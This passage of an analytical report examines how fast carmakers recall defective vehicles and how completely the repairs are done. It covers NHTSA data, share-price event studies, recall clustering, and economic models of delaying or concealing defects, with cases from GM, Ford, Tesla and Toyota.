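Nissan has the longest average wait, but Ford had more than eight times as many slow recalls. Nissan's average is also unstable because it is based on only a dozen recalls. It was 245 days in NHTSA's previous annual report, which covered 2020 to 2024. Tesla is not on the list, either because it filed fewer than 75 recalls or because its waits were shorter. In February 2026, 45 recalls had gone more than 60 days without any remedy, including 17 from Ford and one from Tesla.

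These figures are a poor guide to a company's willingness to act, because they count time only from the date the company files. A manufacturer that warns owners at once, before it has parts, will score worse than one that says nothing until the parts are in stock, as some GM staff wanted to do with the ignition switch. A regulator that ranked companies on this measure alone would encourage them to delay warnings.

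### How many vehicles get the repair

The average completion rate for vehicle recalls filed in 2024 was 73.4 percent, up from 61.5 percent for those filed in 2021. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), which gives larger recalls more weight and leaves out heavy vehicles, found that major manufacturers had repaired 61 percent of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by each recall's fifth quarterly report. The completion rate excludes vehicles that the manufacturer reports as scrapped, stolen or exported, and NHTSA cannot independently check those numbers or the number of repairs.

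Rates vary widely between manufacturers and from year to year. Subaru averaged more than 80 percent for recalls filed from 2018 to 2022, while BMW averaged 49 percent. Mercedes-Benz's rate rose from 24.5 percent for its 2019 recalls to 90.3 percent for its 2020 recalls. GM's rate fell from 78.2 percent in 2019 to 39.6 percent in 2021. These swings may reflect changes in the mix of vehicles recalled more than changes in company culture, which seldom happen that fast.

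The share of recalled vehicles that get repaired depends most on their age. When the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, owners had about 84 percent of the vehicles repaired, far more than in recalls of older ones. Owners take new cars back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older cars change hands and the manufacturer loses track of them. The repair rate also falls with delay, from roughly 80 percent when a remedy is available within 60 days to roughly 50 percent when it takes more than a year, presumably because some owners give up or forget.

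The recall of defective airbags from the supplier Takata allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because many manufacturers had to replace similar parts. Mercedes-Benz completed 12.2 percent of its Takata repairs by the fifth quarter, compared with 70.2 percent in its other recalls. Honda had a much smaller gap. That may reflect greater effort, but the companies also differed in the age of their cars and in when they could get replacement airbags. NHTSA warns that it is difficult to conclude that any manufacturer "truly performed 'better'" than another.

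### Wireless fixes beyond Tesla

Wireless updates avoid many of these problems. NHTSA counts the vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied at least partly over the air.

| Recall year | All manufacturers | Tesla | Ford | General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 11,728 | 0 | 312,469 |
| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 3,738,144 | 128,552 | 1,078,843 |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 2,569,151 | 6,769 | 60,154 |
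| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 5,098,363 | 391 | 471,140 |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 679,242 | 2,365,332 | 147,444 |

Tesla accounted for 75 percent of these vehicles in 2024 but only 15 percent in 2025, when Ford accounted for more than half. A few huge recalls dominate each year's total, so this change does not show that Tesla's software became safer or that Ford's became worse. Fiat Chrysler's total for 2024, 1,033,433 vehicles, matches the size of one recall, and three Tesla recalls that year together covered 4.7 million vehicles. The totals also overstate the number of different cars involved, because a car recalled three times is counted three times.

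NHTSA includes recalls in which some vehicles still needed a workshop visit, so Ford's 2.4 million vehicles may not all have been completely fixed wirelessly. Even so, Tesla is no longer unusual in being able to repair cars this way. Researchers could therefore better test whether cheap repairs lead to faster decisions by comparing how long Ford or GM took to recall cars for software faults before and after the company could send wireless updates. They would need the dates of the companies' decisions as well as the number of cars.

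### From awareness to decision

Manufacturers include those dates in the chronologies they send to NHTSA, but for years nobody had gathered them into one file. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) did so in *The Recall Decision Exposed* for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018. They turned each company's written account into a list of dated events and counted the days between the company becoming aware of the defect and deciding on a recall. They also recorded the number of steps in the decision and whether a supplier was involved. A senior NHTSA official told them that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse.

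Carmakers take an average of 465 days to recall vehicles after becoming aware of a defect, according to *Journalists and social media users are key drivers behind product recall decisions* (Astvansh, 2024). The average for health-care manufacturers is 136 days. The difference might reflect stricter supervision of medical products or the kinds of fault involved.

The time from awareness to recall varies widely. Damavandi and Astvansh combined the timing data with their own file of NHTSA investigations. For recalls connected with an investigation, the average time was 579 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary) of 646 days. When the standard deviation of a waiting time exceeds its average, a minority of very long waits is usually pulling the average up. The typical wait is then shorter than the average, and a company with one or two very slow cases can look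 slow in general.

GM decided on its recall 619 days after its tests confirmed that the ignition switch was weak, which is about a third longer than the industry average and close to the average for investigated defects. The delay for which prosecutors charged GM was therefore fairly ordinary in length, but the concealment set the case apart.

Average response times depend heavily on which dates are used. The 84-day average that GM presented to NHTSA in 2013 was less than a fifth of the industry's, more likely because GM started counting later than because it acted faster.

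Studies of individual manufacturers have the same problem. Damavandi and Astvansh summarise a 2018 study of 12 car brands in which Majid and Bapuji found that companies with headquarters outside the United States took longer to recall cars than American ones. But Majid and Bapuji counted from the date of manufacture, so their figure includes the years before a fault appeared as well as any delay by the company afterwards.

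The kind of defect also affects the timing. In *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, Ni and Huang (2018) found that large carmakers took longer to issue a recall after the first report of a suspected fault if the report came from outside the company, a supplier was responsible, the fault lay in the design, or more models were affected. Companies with more past recalls were quicker. A simple ranking by average delay would therefore penalise a company that sells many models or relies heavily on suppliers.

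The result about outside reports is awkward for manufacturers, since a central failure in the GM case was that engineers did not use a state trooper's warning. But outsiders' reports may also be vaguer and harder to check than a company's own test results. Ni and Huang's comparison cannot show how much of the delay came from companies neglecting outside reports and how much came from the quality of the reports.

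### What companies know before an investigation

By the time NHTSA opened an investigation, the agency had received 44 complaints on average about the suspected fault, and the manufacturer had received 222. A few very large cases raise both averages, but manufacturers had more complaints than the agency in every year except 2016. Most drivers complain to a dealer and may never have heard of NHTSA.

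The median time from the first complaint to the opening of an investigation was 567 days, and the longest was almost 16 years. The median investigation lasted 212 days. The typical wait before an investigation was therefore longer than the investigation itself, although a single early complaint may not give anyone much to act on.

Of the 577 investigations that NHTSA closed, 268 led to no recall and the other 309 led to 914 recalls. In 290 cases, the manufacturer had filed a recall before NHTSA closed the investigation. This suggests that companies respond to the pressure of an open case and rarely wait for an order, but it does not prove this, because some companies would have recalled the vehicles anyway and some investigations concerned earlier recalls.

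### Severe defects took longer to recall

Eilert, Jayachandran, Kalaignanam and colleagues (2017) studied 381 NHTSA investigations from 1999 to 2012 and found that the more severe the potential harm, the more time passed between the opening of the investigation and the recall. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies put safety first.

Announcing a severe defect invites lawsuits and bad publicity, so managers may hesitate until they are certain, or keep hoping for an innocent explanation. The effect of severity was weaker for brands with a reputation for reliability and for companies that had issued many recalls recently. Such companies may have more to lose by waiting or more practice in deciding, though neither explanation follows directly from the data.

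A less obvious weakness is that the finding covers only defects that NHTSA investigated. Suppose an industry has 100 severe defects and 100 minor ones. Companies recall 80 of the severe ones within a month on their own, and NHTSA investigates the other 20, which are difficult cases and take 12 months. Companies recall only 20 of the minor ones within a month, and the other 80 take eight months under investigation. In NHTSA's files, recalls would look slower for severe defects, at 12 months against eight. But across all the defects, the average would be about three months for severe ones and more than six for minor ones.

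The finding is therefore good evidence that severe cases take longer once NHTSA is involved, but much weaker evidence that companies respond more slowly to danger in general. It also cannot explain the ignition switch case, because NHTSA had not opened a defect investigation into the switch before GM announced the recall.

Astvansh found that companies recalled fewer units after negative news coverage of their products' safety and more after positive coverage, while critical posts on social media were associated with larger recalls. He suggests that praise gives managers the confidence to disclose bad news, but careful companies may also both earn better coverage and recall more thoroughly. Still, his results are a reason to doubt that hostile reporting reliably makes companies act faster.

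### High recall counts can mean opposite things

Ford recalled more than 12 million vehicles in the first half of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Recall Report* (2026) from BizzyCar, a company that sells recall services. In the second quarter, Ford issued 28 recalls covering 4.1 million vehicles, GM issued nine covering about 361,000, and Tesla issued three covering about 234,000. Ford may build worse cars, or it may look harder for faults and issue recalls sooner, and these counts can't show which. They also aren't adjusted for the number of cars each company has on the road, and Ford has far more than Tesla.

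Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that a recall can be a sign of poor quality, an act of social responsibility or evidence that a company has learned something. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. A company with large recalls in one year may therefore have a better record in later years.

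Whether a recall is voluntary also seems to matter. In Haunschild and Rhee's (2004) study of 2,287 recalls from 1966 to 1999, companies that had made more voluntary recalls later had fewer involuntary ones, whereas past involuntary recalls made no difference. Perhaps companies examine a problem more closely when they choose to deal with it. But companies that volunteer recalls may already be better run, and NHTSA's informal pressure makes the two kinds of recall harder to tell apart.

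Companies can also change their recall counts without changing their cars. Pupovac and colleagues (2022) examined 378 large recalls and found that some manufacturers split one set of affected vehicles into several recalls, which raises the number of recalls but not the number of vehicles recalled. Singh and Grewal (2023) found that companies that spent more on lobbying NHTSA had fewer recalls of both kinds. If the lobbying caused the difference, a low count may partly reflect a company's influence over the regulator.

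### Defects missing from the records

The timing data depend on dates that companies supply. Roddel (2021), reporting on recall research at the University of Notre Dame, noted that NHTSA does not require companies to give the date they learned of a defect, while the US Food and Drug Administration does. Researchers have to infer that date from the company's chronology. If one company starts its chronology with the first odd warranty claim and another starts with the meeting at which engineers confirmed the fault, the more candid company will look slower. Tesla's chronology for the Autopilot recall starts late, which would make the company look much faster than it was.

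A company's average delay also includes only defects that it has recalled. GM's average would have excluded the ignition switch until January 31, 2014, although the delay in recalling it was already one of the longest in the industry. The end date of a data set causes a similar distortion. Records that stop in 2018 omit a defect that a company discovered in 2016 and recalled in 2020, but include one that it discovered in 2016 and recalled six weeks later. Recent defects therefore tend to look as if companies handled them faster.

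Of the 268 investigations that ended without a recall, some probably involved no defect, and in others NHTSA may have lacked the evidence to prove one. The count therefore cannot show how many defects went unrecalled, and it omits defects that nobody reported or investigated.

Studying recalls caused by a shared supplier can help researchers avoid some of these problems. When several carmakers have bought the same faulty part, they face the same hazard and a similar repair, and the supplier's warnings may reach them at about the same time. Researchers could measure every company's response time from the day the supplier sent its warning, rather than from a date each company chose. The file compiled by Astvansh and colleagues already shows which recalls involved a supplier.

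## Share prices and sales after recalls

Recall records give the dates of a company's decisions but not their cost. Researchers have tried to measure that cost from share prices. If a recall makes a company's share price fall sharply, its managers have a reason to build safer cars but also a reason to delay the recall.

### How an event study works

An event study compares how a share moved around an announcement with how it would probably have moved otherwise. The researcher starts with a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, used 120 trading days and stopped ten days before each recall, so that leaked news would not distort the baseline. These days show how the share normally moves with the market:

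expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a carmaker has an α of 0.02 percent and a β of 1.2, and announces a recall on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.10% | −0.40% |
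| 0 | −0.50% | −0.58% | −2.10% | −1.52% |
| +1 | +0.20% | +0.26% | +0.90% | +0.64% |

The three abnormal returns add up to −1.28 percent, or $640 million for a company worth $50 billion. This fall may be noise. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a day, the three-day total has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a fall of 1.28 points is within the normal range. If 100 unrelated recalls showed the same average fall, the standard deviation of that average would be only 0.26 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

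The method also assumes that the announcement surprised investors. If a recall will cost the company K, and investors already give it a probability p, the announcement lowers the company's market value by only (1 − p)K. If they thought the recall was 80 percent likely, the fall reflects only a fifth of the cost. Gao, Xie and colleagues note that companies often anticipate a recall months or years before announcing it. Investors know less, but they can follow a federal investigation. For example, a small fall after Tesla's Autopilot recall would not have shown that investors expected it to cost little, because NHTSA had been investigating for almost 28 months.

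### The dispute over the size of the penalty

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied 116 major recalls by GM, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The company's shares lost an average of 1.6 percent over the 11 trading days around the first news of a recall, or about $141 million per recall in 1981 dollars. That was roughly $200 per car, while GM spent about $35 per car on recalls in 1982. Jarrell and Peltzman attributed much of the difference to lost goodwill and concluded that carmakers were already paying well over the direct cost of their defects.

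Some of Jarrell and Peltzman's other results fit this explanation badly. The loss did not reliably grow with the number of cars recalled, though they blamed this on crude data about repair costs. Rival carmakers also lost about 1 percent, and between 1975 and 1981 their losses were almost as large as those of the company with the defect. If a recall had merely made buyers distrust Ford, GM should have gained some of them. Investors may have expected stricter regulation of the whole industry, or other bad news about carmakers may have come out in the same weeks. Jarrell and Peltzman thought such a coincidence unlikely, because carmakers' shares did much less badly in periods without recalls.

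Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981. They corrected the classification of some recalls and dropped any that overlapped with another, which left 29. According to Stephan, only one of these had a significant effect on the company's share price, and the average loss shrank from 2.48 percent to 0.31 percent.

One significant result in 29 is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. But the test was unlikely to find more. The spread in Jarrell and Peltzman's figures implies a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for a single recall over 11 days, so a recall would have to move the share price by about 10 percent to be statistically significant. The average of the 29 recalls has a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way, so the cleaned data are compatible with no loss and also with the 1.6 percent loss that Jarrell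 and Peltzman found for the whole period. Hoffer and his colleagues showed that the evidence for a large penalty was weak, but they did not show that recalls cost shareholders nothing.

Later work suggests that the penalty is small and often brief. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) looked at 91 major recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. Shares fell by 0.64 percent over the day before the announcement and the day itself, then rose by 1.11 percent on the sixth and seventh days after it. Jarrell and Peltzman had stopped counting on the fifth day. Nobody has a good explanation for the rebound, which could be an accident of the sample or a correction after investors overreacted. An earlier study, *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (1986), found that prices kept reacting for about two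 months, so the length of the effect is also in dispute.

The initial fall in share prices was significant only for recalls in 1977 and 1978, when NHTSA was enforcing the law vigorously. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988), which used a somewhat different sample, found that losses were concentrated in periods of tighter regulation and at Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy in the late 1970s. Share price losses may therefore add to the pressure from a strict regulator but be a poor substitute for one.

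Stephan's thesis covers 201 more recent recalls, made between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles. He found no statistically significant average loss over any period he tried. In the five days around the announcement, the company's shares did better than expected in 103 cases and worse in 98. He left out Chrysler, which had some of the clearest losses in the older data, because it changed owners so often. Even with that omission, his result makes it hard to believe that a typical large recall costs shareholders several percent.

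An average penalty can influence managers only if they notice it. In Bromiley and Marcus's sample, about 40 percent of the shares rose when a company announced a recall, and on 64 percent of the announcement days the Wall Street Journal carried other stories about the same company. They describe a financial officer at Ford, which faced trials over fuel-tank fires in the Pinto, a small car it sold in the 1970s. Ford's shares fell on the day of an acquittal and rose after the company announced a quarterly loss and cut its dividend. The officer concluded that the share price was a poor guide to how the company was doing, and a manager who had watched only a few recalls might well agree.

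### Recalls in clusters

Even a small penalty could affect when a company issues a recall if the penalty depends on what rivals are doing. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues analysed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes others more likely. They found that 73 percent of the recalls fell in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and contained one leading recall and 7.6 that followed it.

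Clusters alone are weak evidence that companies respond to one another. The sample averages one recall every 5.6 days, so 34 days would contain about six even if the dates were random. The influence of one recall on the next also looks modest. In one check, a recall raised the daily chance of further recalls to 2 to 8 percent above its usual level for about two weeks. If a model's usual chance was 1 in 1,000 a day, it would rise to at most 1.08 in 1,000. The large sample makes such an effect easy to detect, but most recalls in a cluster would probably have happened at about that time anyway.

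The share-price penalty for leading recalls was up to 67 percent larger than for the recalls that followed. From the day before the announcement to five trading days after it, shares lost an average of 0.89 percent for leading recalls and 0.22 percent for following ones. Much of that gap reflects differences between the companies and the recalls. Adjusting for these reduced the gap to between 0.11 and 0.15 percentage points, which is probably closer to the basis of the 67 percent figure. For a company worth $30 billion, about the sample average, the adjusted gap is $33 million to $45 million, and it disappeared within a few weeks. The benefit of following also weakened as more time passed after the leading recall.

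### Are companies hiding?

According to the paper, these results suggest that carmakers, consciously or not, hold recalls back until a rival has gone first. Roddel quotes the paper's example from August 2017, when Ford recalled cars over leaky fuel-tank valves and, within days, Honda and Chrysler announced recalls over a fuel tank and an oil hose. A company can't normally find a defect, investigate it and decide on a recall in a few days, so Honda and Chrysler must already have been working on theirs. They could have been holding them back, but large carmakers nearly always have several possible recalls under review, so the timing could also be a coincidence.

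Shared suppliers don't explain most of the clusters, although one faulty part can force several companies to act at once. Only 81 of the 266 clusters included a later recall involving the same component as the first, even though components were grouped into broad categories such as brakes or steering. Coming after another company's recall also softened the fall in share price nearly as much when the component was different as when it was the same. This favours the idea that investors pay less attention to later recalls in a cluster, whatever the part.

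Regulatory attention is harder to rule out. NHTSA may press several manufacturers in the same weeks, or ask them for data on similar faults. The study allowed for differences between quarters, but that would not remove the effect of a burst of activity within a single quarter. A rival's recall may also prompt a company to recheck its own files, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its test records. In that case, the clustered recalls would happen earlier than they otherwise would have. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, a theoretical paper by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, likewise predicts that bad market news can prompt a company to release its own bad news immediately.

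Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking how long each company had known about its defect. If companies hide behind another company's recall, those that follow should have had their own recalls ready before the leading one and then delayed them. The paper had no such dates for cars and proposes that NHTSA require them. The recall chronologies that Astvansh and his colleagues compiled would allow at least a rough test.

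Hiding among rivals' recalls also cannot explain the longest delays. The average gap before a new cluster is 16 days, so a company that wants cover has to wait only weeks. The paper mentions GM's ignition switch as a delay that clustering might help explain, but GM had dozens of chances to follow a rival during the 20 months after its tests. The two inquiries traced that delay to other causes, including a wish to have parts and a complete explanation ready. Waiting for rivals probably accounts for, at most, a small part of the industry's average of 465 days between awareness and recall.

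### Whether it pays to act early

Findings on when managers should recall a product seem contradictory. Eilert and colleagues found that companies took longer to recall products with severe defects, and that investors punished longer delays. By contrast, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, found that share prices fell further when companies responded proactively to complaints than when they were more passive. Their study covered consumer products overseen by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a separate federal agency. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, found that the first carmaker in a market segment to recall had an advantage in sales. Waiting behind competitors also had advantages, but they diminished with time.

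*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) found that medical device companies were slower to recall products when their chief executives owned more of the company. A 2 percent increase in the chief executive's stake was associated with a 26-day delay, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Delay made the fall in the share price larger, particularly for severe problems. Chief executives with larger stakes had more to lose from that fall, and may have delayed in the hope of avoiding a recall altogether.

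The apparent conflict is smaller once the different delays are set side by side.

| Study | What the authors compared | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Position among rivals' recalls | Larger fall in share price for the first |
| Eilert and colleagues | Time from the opening of an NHTSA investigation to the recall | Larger penalty for longer delays |
| Chen, Ganesan and Liu | Proactive and passive responses to complaints | Larger fall for proactive companies |
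| Kumar and colleagues | Order among competitors, and time since a competitor's recall | Better sales for the first; a diminishing benefit from waiting |
| Kumar and colleagues | Time from the defect report to telling owners that a remedy is ready | Worse performance for slow remedies |
| Darby and colleagues | Time taken to start a medical-device recall | Larger fall for longer delays |

Several of these results can apply to the same recall. If a carmaker files a recall after a two-year investigation but only four days after a rival, its share price may fall more because of the long investigation and less because the rival filed first. Shareholders would lose least if the company decided quickly, announced just after another firm and had the parts ready, but no company can count on a rival's timing.

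The sharpest disagreement is between Eilert's group and Chen's. Chen and his colleagues suggest that investors see a swift recall as a sign that the problem must be serious. Surprise could also explain why shares fall more after a swift recall. If a recall costs a company 2 percent of its value and investors had given it a 10 percent chance, the shares fall by 1.8 percent at the announcement. If complaints and injuries had already raised the chance to 70 percent, the shares fall by only 0.6 percent, because most of the loss happened earlier. A study that measured only the fall at the announcement would make waiting look better, though both companies lost the same amount.

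Surprise cannot explain Eilert's result, since a long investigation should make the recall less of a shock. The severity of the defects might explain it, because the severe defects in that study were also recalled more slowly, and statistical controls for severity are never perfect. Nobody has compared a company that recalled a defect promptly with one that recalled the same defect late, following their share prices from the first warning. Without that comparison, these studies are weak evidence that companies are punished for honesty, and only slightly better evidence that they are punished for delay.

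### Lost sales

Customers can punish a company most directly by not buying its products, but the lost sales seem too small to account for the losses that Jarrell and Peltzman estimated. Earlier research cited by Bromiley and Marcus found that sales of a recalled model fell by about 5 percent for a month. For a model selling 20,000 cars a month, that is 1,000 cars, or less than $2 million in profit at early-1980s margins and prices. Sales can fall further in a notorious case. Ford sold 33,000 fewer Pintos in the year after their 1978 recall, even though it paid dealers a $325 bonus for each one they sold. The Pinto was also an old model by then, so the recall may not have been the only reason.

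*Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, a study of large car recalls, found that only recalls made early in a model's life significantly affected its later sales. If that is right, a company has the most to lose from a recall when it would protect the most people, before most of the cars have been sold. GM was in that position in 2005, when its engineers rejected the better key for the Cobalt, which had been on sale for about a year. Kumar and colleagues found an advantage for the first company to recall, which gives companies a reason to act sooner, but that advantage depends on recalling before competitors, not on the model's age.

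### What share prices leave out

A death affects a company's share price only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. Bromiley and Marcus used published figures on the Pinto to estimate how much this expected payment can differ from the real harm. All amounts are in 1981 dollars and cover 1.5 million cars.

| Effect on Ford | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not correcting the fuel tank | +$16.5 million | +$34.5 million |
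| Profit from launching the car sooner | +$12.4 million | +$20.1 million |
| Lawsuits and related costs | −$23.6 million | −$33.6 million |
| Net gain without a recall | $5.3 million | $21.0 million |

NHTSA had counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries, yet on these figures Ford would have gained financially from selling the defective car if there had been no recall. The recall cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. Dividing the gain by that cost gives the chance of a recall at which selling the car stops being profitable, which is between about 4 percent and 62 percent. Bromiley and Marcus's estimates are rough and were made years afterwards, but they suggest that lawsuits alone would not have deterred Ford, and that the prospect of a recall would have done so only if managers thought it reasonably likely.

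Many injured people never sue, and some cannot. Candice Anderson believed for ten years that she had caused the crash that killed her fiancé, so she had no reason to blame GM's ignition switch. Others die without close relatives, miss a legal deadline or have a claim against a company that has gone bankrupt. Marcus and Bromiley add that courts have trouble assigning a dollar value to pain and death, and that no payment reverses either. This harm lowers a company's share price only if it also leads to a recall, a fine or lost customers.

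A fall in the share price comes when the company announces the recall rather than when it sells the defective car, because investors can't penalise a defect they don't know about. The prospect of a fall may encourage careful engineering before a product goes on sale, but it also gives managers who later find a defect a reason to keep quiet.

Several of the companies compared here, including Cruise, Waymo and Character.AI, had no share price of their own. Their managers also had to satisfy investors, but event studies of listed carmakers show little about how those investors reacted.

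## Models and experiments on the decision to delay

Managers often have to decide whether to recall a product before anyone is sure that the defect exists. Economists and management researchers have modelled that decision, and a few have run experiments on people who make it.

### When waiting is cheaper

The simplest version fits in one line of algebra. The figures here are invented. A company believes with probability p that a defect is real. It can pay C to fix the product now, or it can wait a year and learn the truth. If the defect turns out to be real, the company then pays C plus H, its liability to the people hurt during that year. If not, it pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs p(C + H) on average, and acting now is cheaper if

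C < p(C + H), or equivalently C < pH/(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and H = $5 million, the threshold is $2.1 million.

| Repair | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice | Expected penalty that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless fix | $0.5 million | $1.7 million | Act now | – |
| Dealer repair | $70 million | $22.5 million | Wait | $158 million |
| Wireless fix that disables a feature worth $30 million in sales | $30.5 million | $10.7 million | Wait | $66 million |

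The company sends out the cheap software fix at once and delays the dealer repair, although drivers face the same danger in both cases. It also delays a wireless fix that makes the product less attractive, because lost sales add to the cost of the fix. Tesla faced this kind of choice over stricter monitoring of drivers on Autopilot, though nobody outside Tesla knows how much it expected to lose.

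The last column gives the penalty for late reporting that the company would have to expect, if the defect proved real, for it to act sooner. NHTSA's maximum fine of about $139 million is too small to bring the dealer repair forward, even if the company were certain to pay it. If the company thought it had only a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine would have to be about $790 million. GM forfeited $900 million over the ignition switch, but for concealing a known defect, and a company waiting for better evidence would expect to pay far less.

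Waiting is not always wrong. With a 70 percent chance that nothing is the matter, a $70 million repair may waste money that could save more lives elsewhere. But H includes only what the company expects to pay. Suppose the deaths and injuries during the year amount to $200 million of harm, of which victims recover $5 million. Counting all the harm raises the threshold to about $86 million, so the $70 million dealer repair should go ahead now.

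The model cannot explain why a company would wait once it knows the defect is real (p = 1). The company has to pay for the repair anyway, and waiting only adds to its liability. GM was close to that position after its tests in May 2012. Waiting can save money only if the company has some hope of avoiding the recall altogether or gains something in the meantime. The published models cover both possibilities.

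### Hiding a defect from the regulator

Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020), in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, modelled a company that receives a private, possibly mistaken warning of a defect and chooses whether to report it. If it reports the warning, the regulator decides whether to investigate immediately. If it keeps quiet, customers' complaints may prompt an investigation later, and the more harmful the defect, the more likely this is. Any investigation that confirms the defect leads to a recall and full compensation. It may also expose any concealment, which brings a penalty. If nobody ever investigates, the company pays only for the part of the harm that customers recover in court.

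The model compares two disclosure rules. NHTSA announces an investigation when it opens one, while the British regulator tells the public only if it finds a defect. In the model, customers who hear of an investigation treat the defect as certain until the investigation ends, and some of them don't buy the car.

Under both rules, companies hide defects that probably exist but would do only moderate harm, because there is a good chance of no investigation. Under the American rule, they also hide some defects that would do more harm, especially when they are less sure the defect exists. A public investigation would cost them sales even if the car turned out to be safe. Companies report the mildest defects under either rule, because the regulator would not act on the report, so they lose nothing by making it and avoid any penalty.

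Cho and his colleagues illustrated their model with figures from Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010 over sudden acceleration. They put the harm from deaths and injuries at about $1 billion and the cost of the recall at $2 billion, or $125 and $250 per car across eight million cars. They assumed that an investigation takes up one of a model's five years on sale, that a later investigation has a 20 percent chance of exposing concealment, and that customers recover 20 percent of the harm if nobody investigates. For a defect that certainly exists, their equations give the following costs per car that the company would normally sell.

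| Cost to the company | Report, British rule | Conceal, British rule | Report, American rule | Conceal, American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during an investigation | $0 | $0 | $25 | $6 |
| Recall and compensation after an investigation | $75 | $56 | $70 | $55 |
| Penalty for concealment | $0 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Lawsuits if nobody investigates | $0 | $19 | $0 | $19 |
| Total | $75 | $83 | $95 | $88 |

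Reporting costs a company less than concealment under the British rule but more under the American one. Toyota paid a $1.2 billion penalty for hiding the problem. On these figures, a penalty slightly more than twice that size would make reporting the cheaper choice in the United States, as would doubling the chance of exposure to about 41 percent.

The recall costs look low because the model begins on the day the car goes on sale, so a company that reports the defect at once has sold only a fifth of its cars by the end of the investigation. This describes GM's position with the Cobalt in 2004 better than in 2012, when it had sold the affected cars years earlier.

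Cho and colleagues conclude that confidential investigations generally produce higher social welfare, except when a defect is very harmful, likely to occur and very expensive to repair. But their measure of welfare includes the manufacturer's profit. Customers often come to more harm under the British rule because they keep buying a car without knowing that it is under investigation. The British rule is better for customers mainly when the American rule leads the company to hide the defect or makes the regulator reluctant to investigate. The regulator in the model is reluctant because it counts lost car sales as a cost of investigating. When Cho and colleagues made the regulator care more about injuries, it investigated more readily, but companies also hid more defects.

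They did not test the model against recall records. They point out that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain, but this is weak support, because America has far more cars and a system that investigates in private might expose fewer cover-ups. The Toyota figures are also open to dispute. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, cite the same recalls as possibly unnecessary. If they were, $125 a car overstates the harm.

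The paper makes four proposals:

- NHTSA could put more staff on potentially serious defects, so that investigations end sooner and companies lose fewer sales.
- It could tell the public how likely a defect is, for example with red, orange and yellow labels. In the Toyota example, the worst defect that a company would hide does $227 of harm per car. If customers judged the odds correctly, that would fall to $165.
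- It could investigate in confidence only when the possible harm is significant.
- It could keep the preliminary evaluation confidential and announce only the engineering analysis that may follow.

Faster investigations are the easiest of these proposals to defend, because they help customers whether or not the model is right. The two proposals for secrecy are a gamble, because they would withhold warnings from people already driving the cars, including some about the most dangerous defects, in exchange for reports that companies might not make. NHTSA usually finishes a preliminary evaluation within four months, according to the agency guidance that Cho and colleagues cite, but even that is a long time to leave drivers unwarned that their car may catch fire.

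### Selling more cars first

A company can gain from delaying a recall even if it expects to conduct one eventually. In *Before It's Too Late*, Mao, Dong and Lee (2021) modelled a product whose sales start slowly, speed up as early customers influence others, and fall once most interested people own one. Bad publicity from a recall does more damage early in that cycle. Waiting protects sales, but it leaves the company with more units to recall and a penalty that grows with the delay.

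Researchers found that a company will consider delaying a recall if it notices the defect early, if publicity about the recall would hurt sales badly, and if its profit on each unit is high compared with the cost of recalling one.

In another invented example, a carmaker sells 20,000 cars a month at a profit of $3,000 each. An immediate recall would cut sales by 5 percent for six months, costing the company $18 million in profit. Waiting 18 months would avoid the lost sales but add 360,000 cars to the recall. Leaving aside injuries and penalties, waiting is cheaper if each repair costs $30, because the extra repairs come to $10.8 million. If each repair costs $100, they come to $36 million, and an immediate recall is cheaper.

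In this model, the company delays a cheap repair and goes ahead with an expensive one, the opposite of the result in the simpler model. The simpler model fixed the number of cars and allowed for the company to learn that it had no defect to fix. In this one, the company knows about the defect and keeps selling cars that have it, so an expensive repair is a reason to stop. Wireless software updates could therefore shorten or lengthen the delay. They remove the cost of the repair as a reason to wait, but they also make it almost free to sell more defective cars in the meantime. A company that mainly fears the publicity of a recall might well wait longer.

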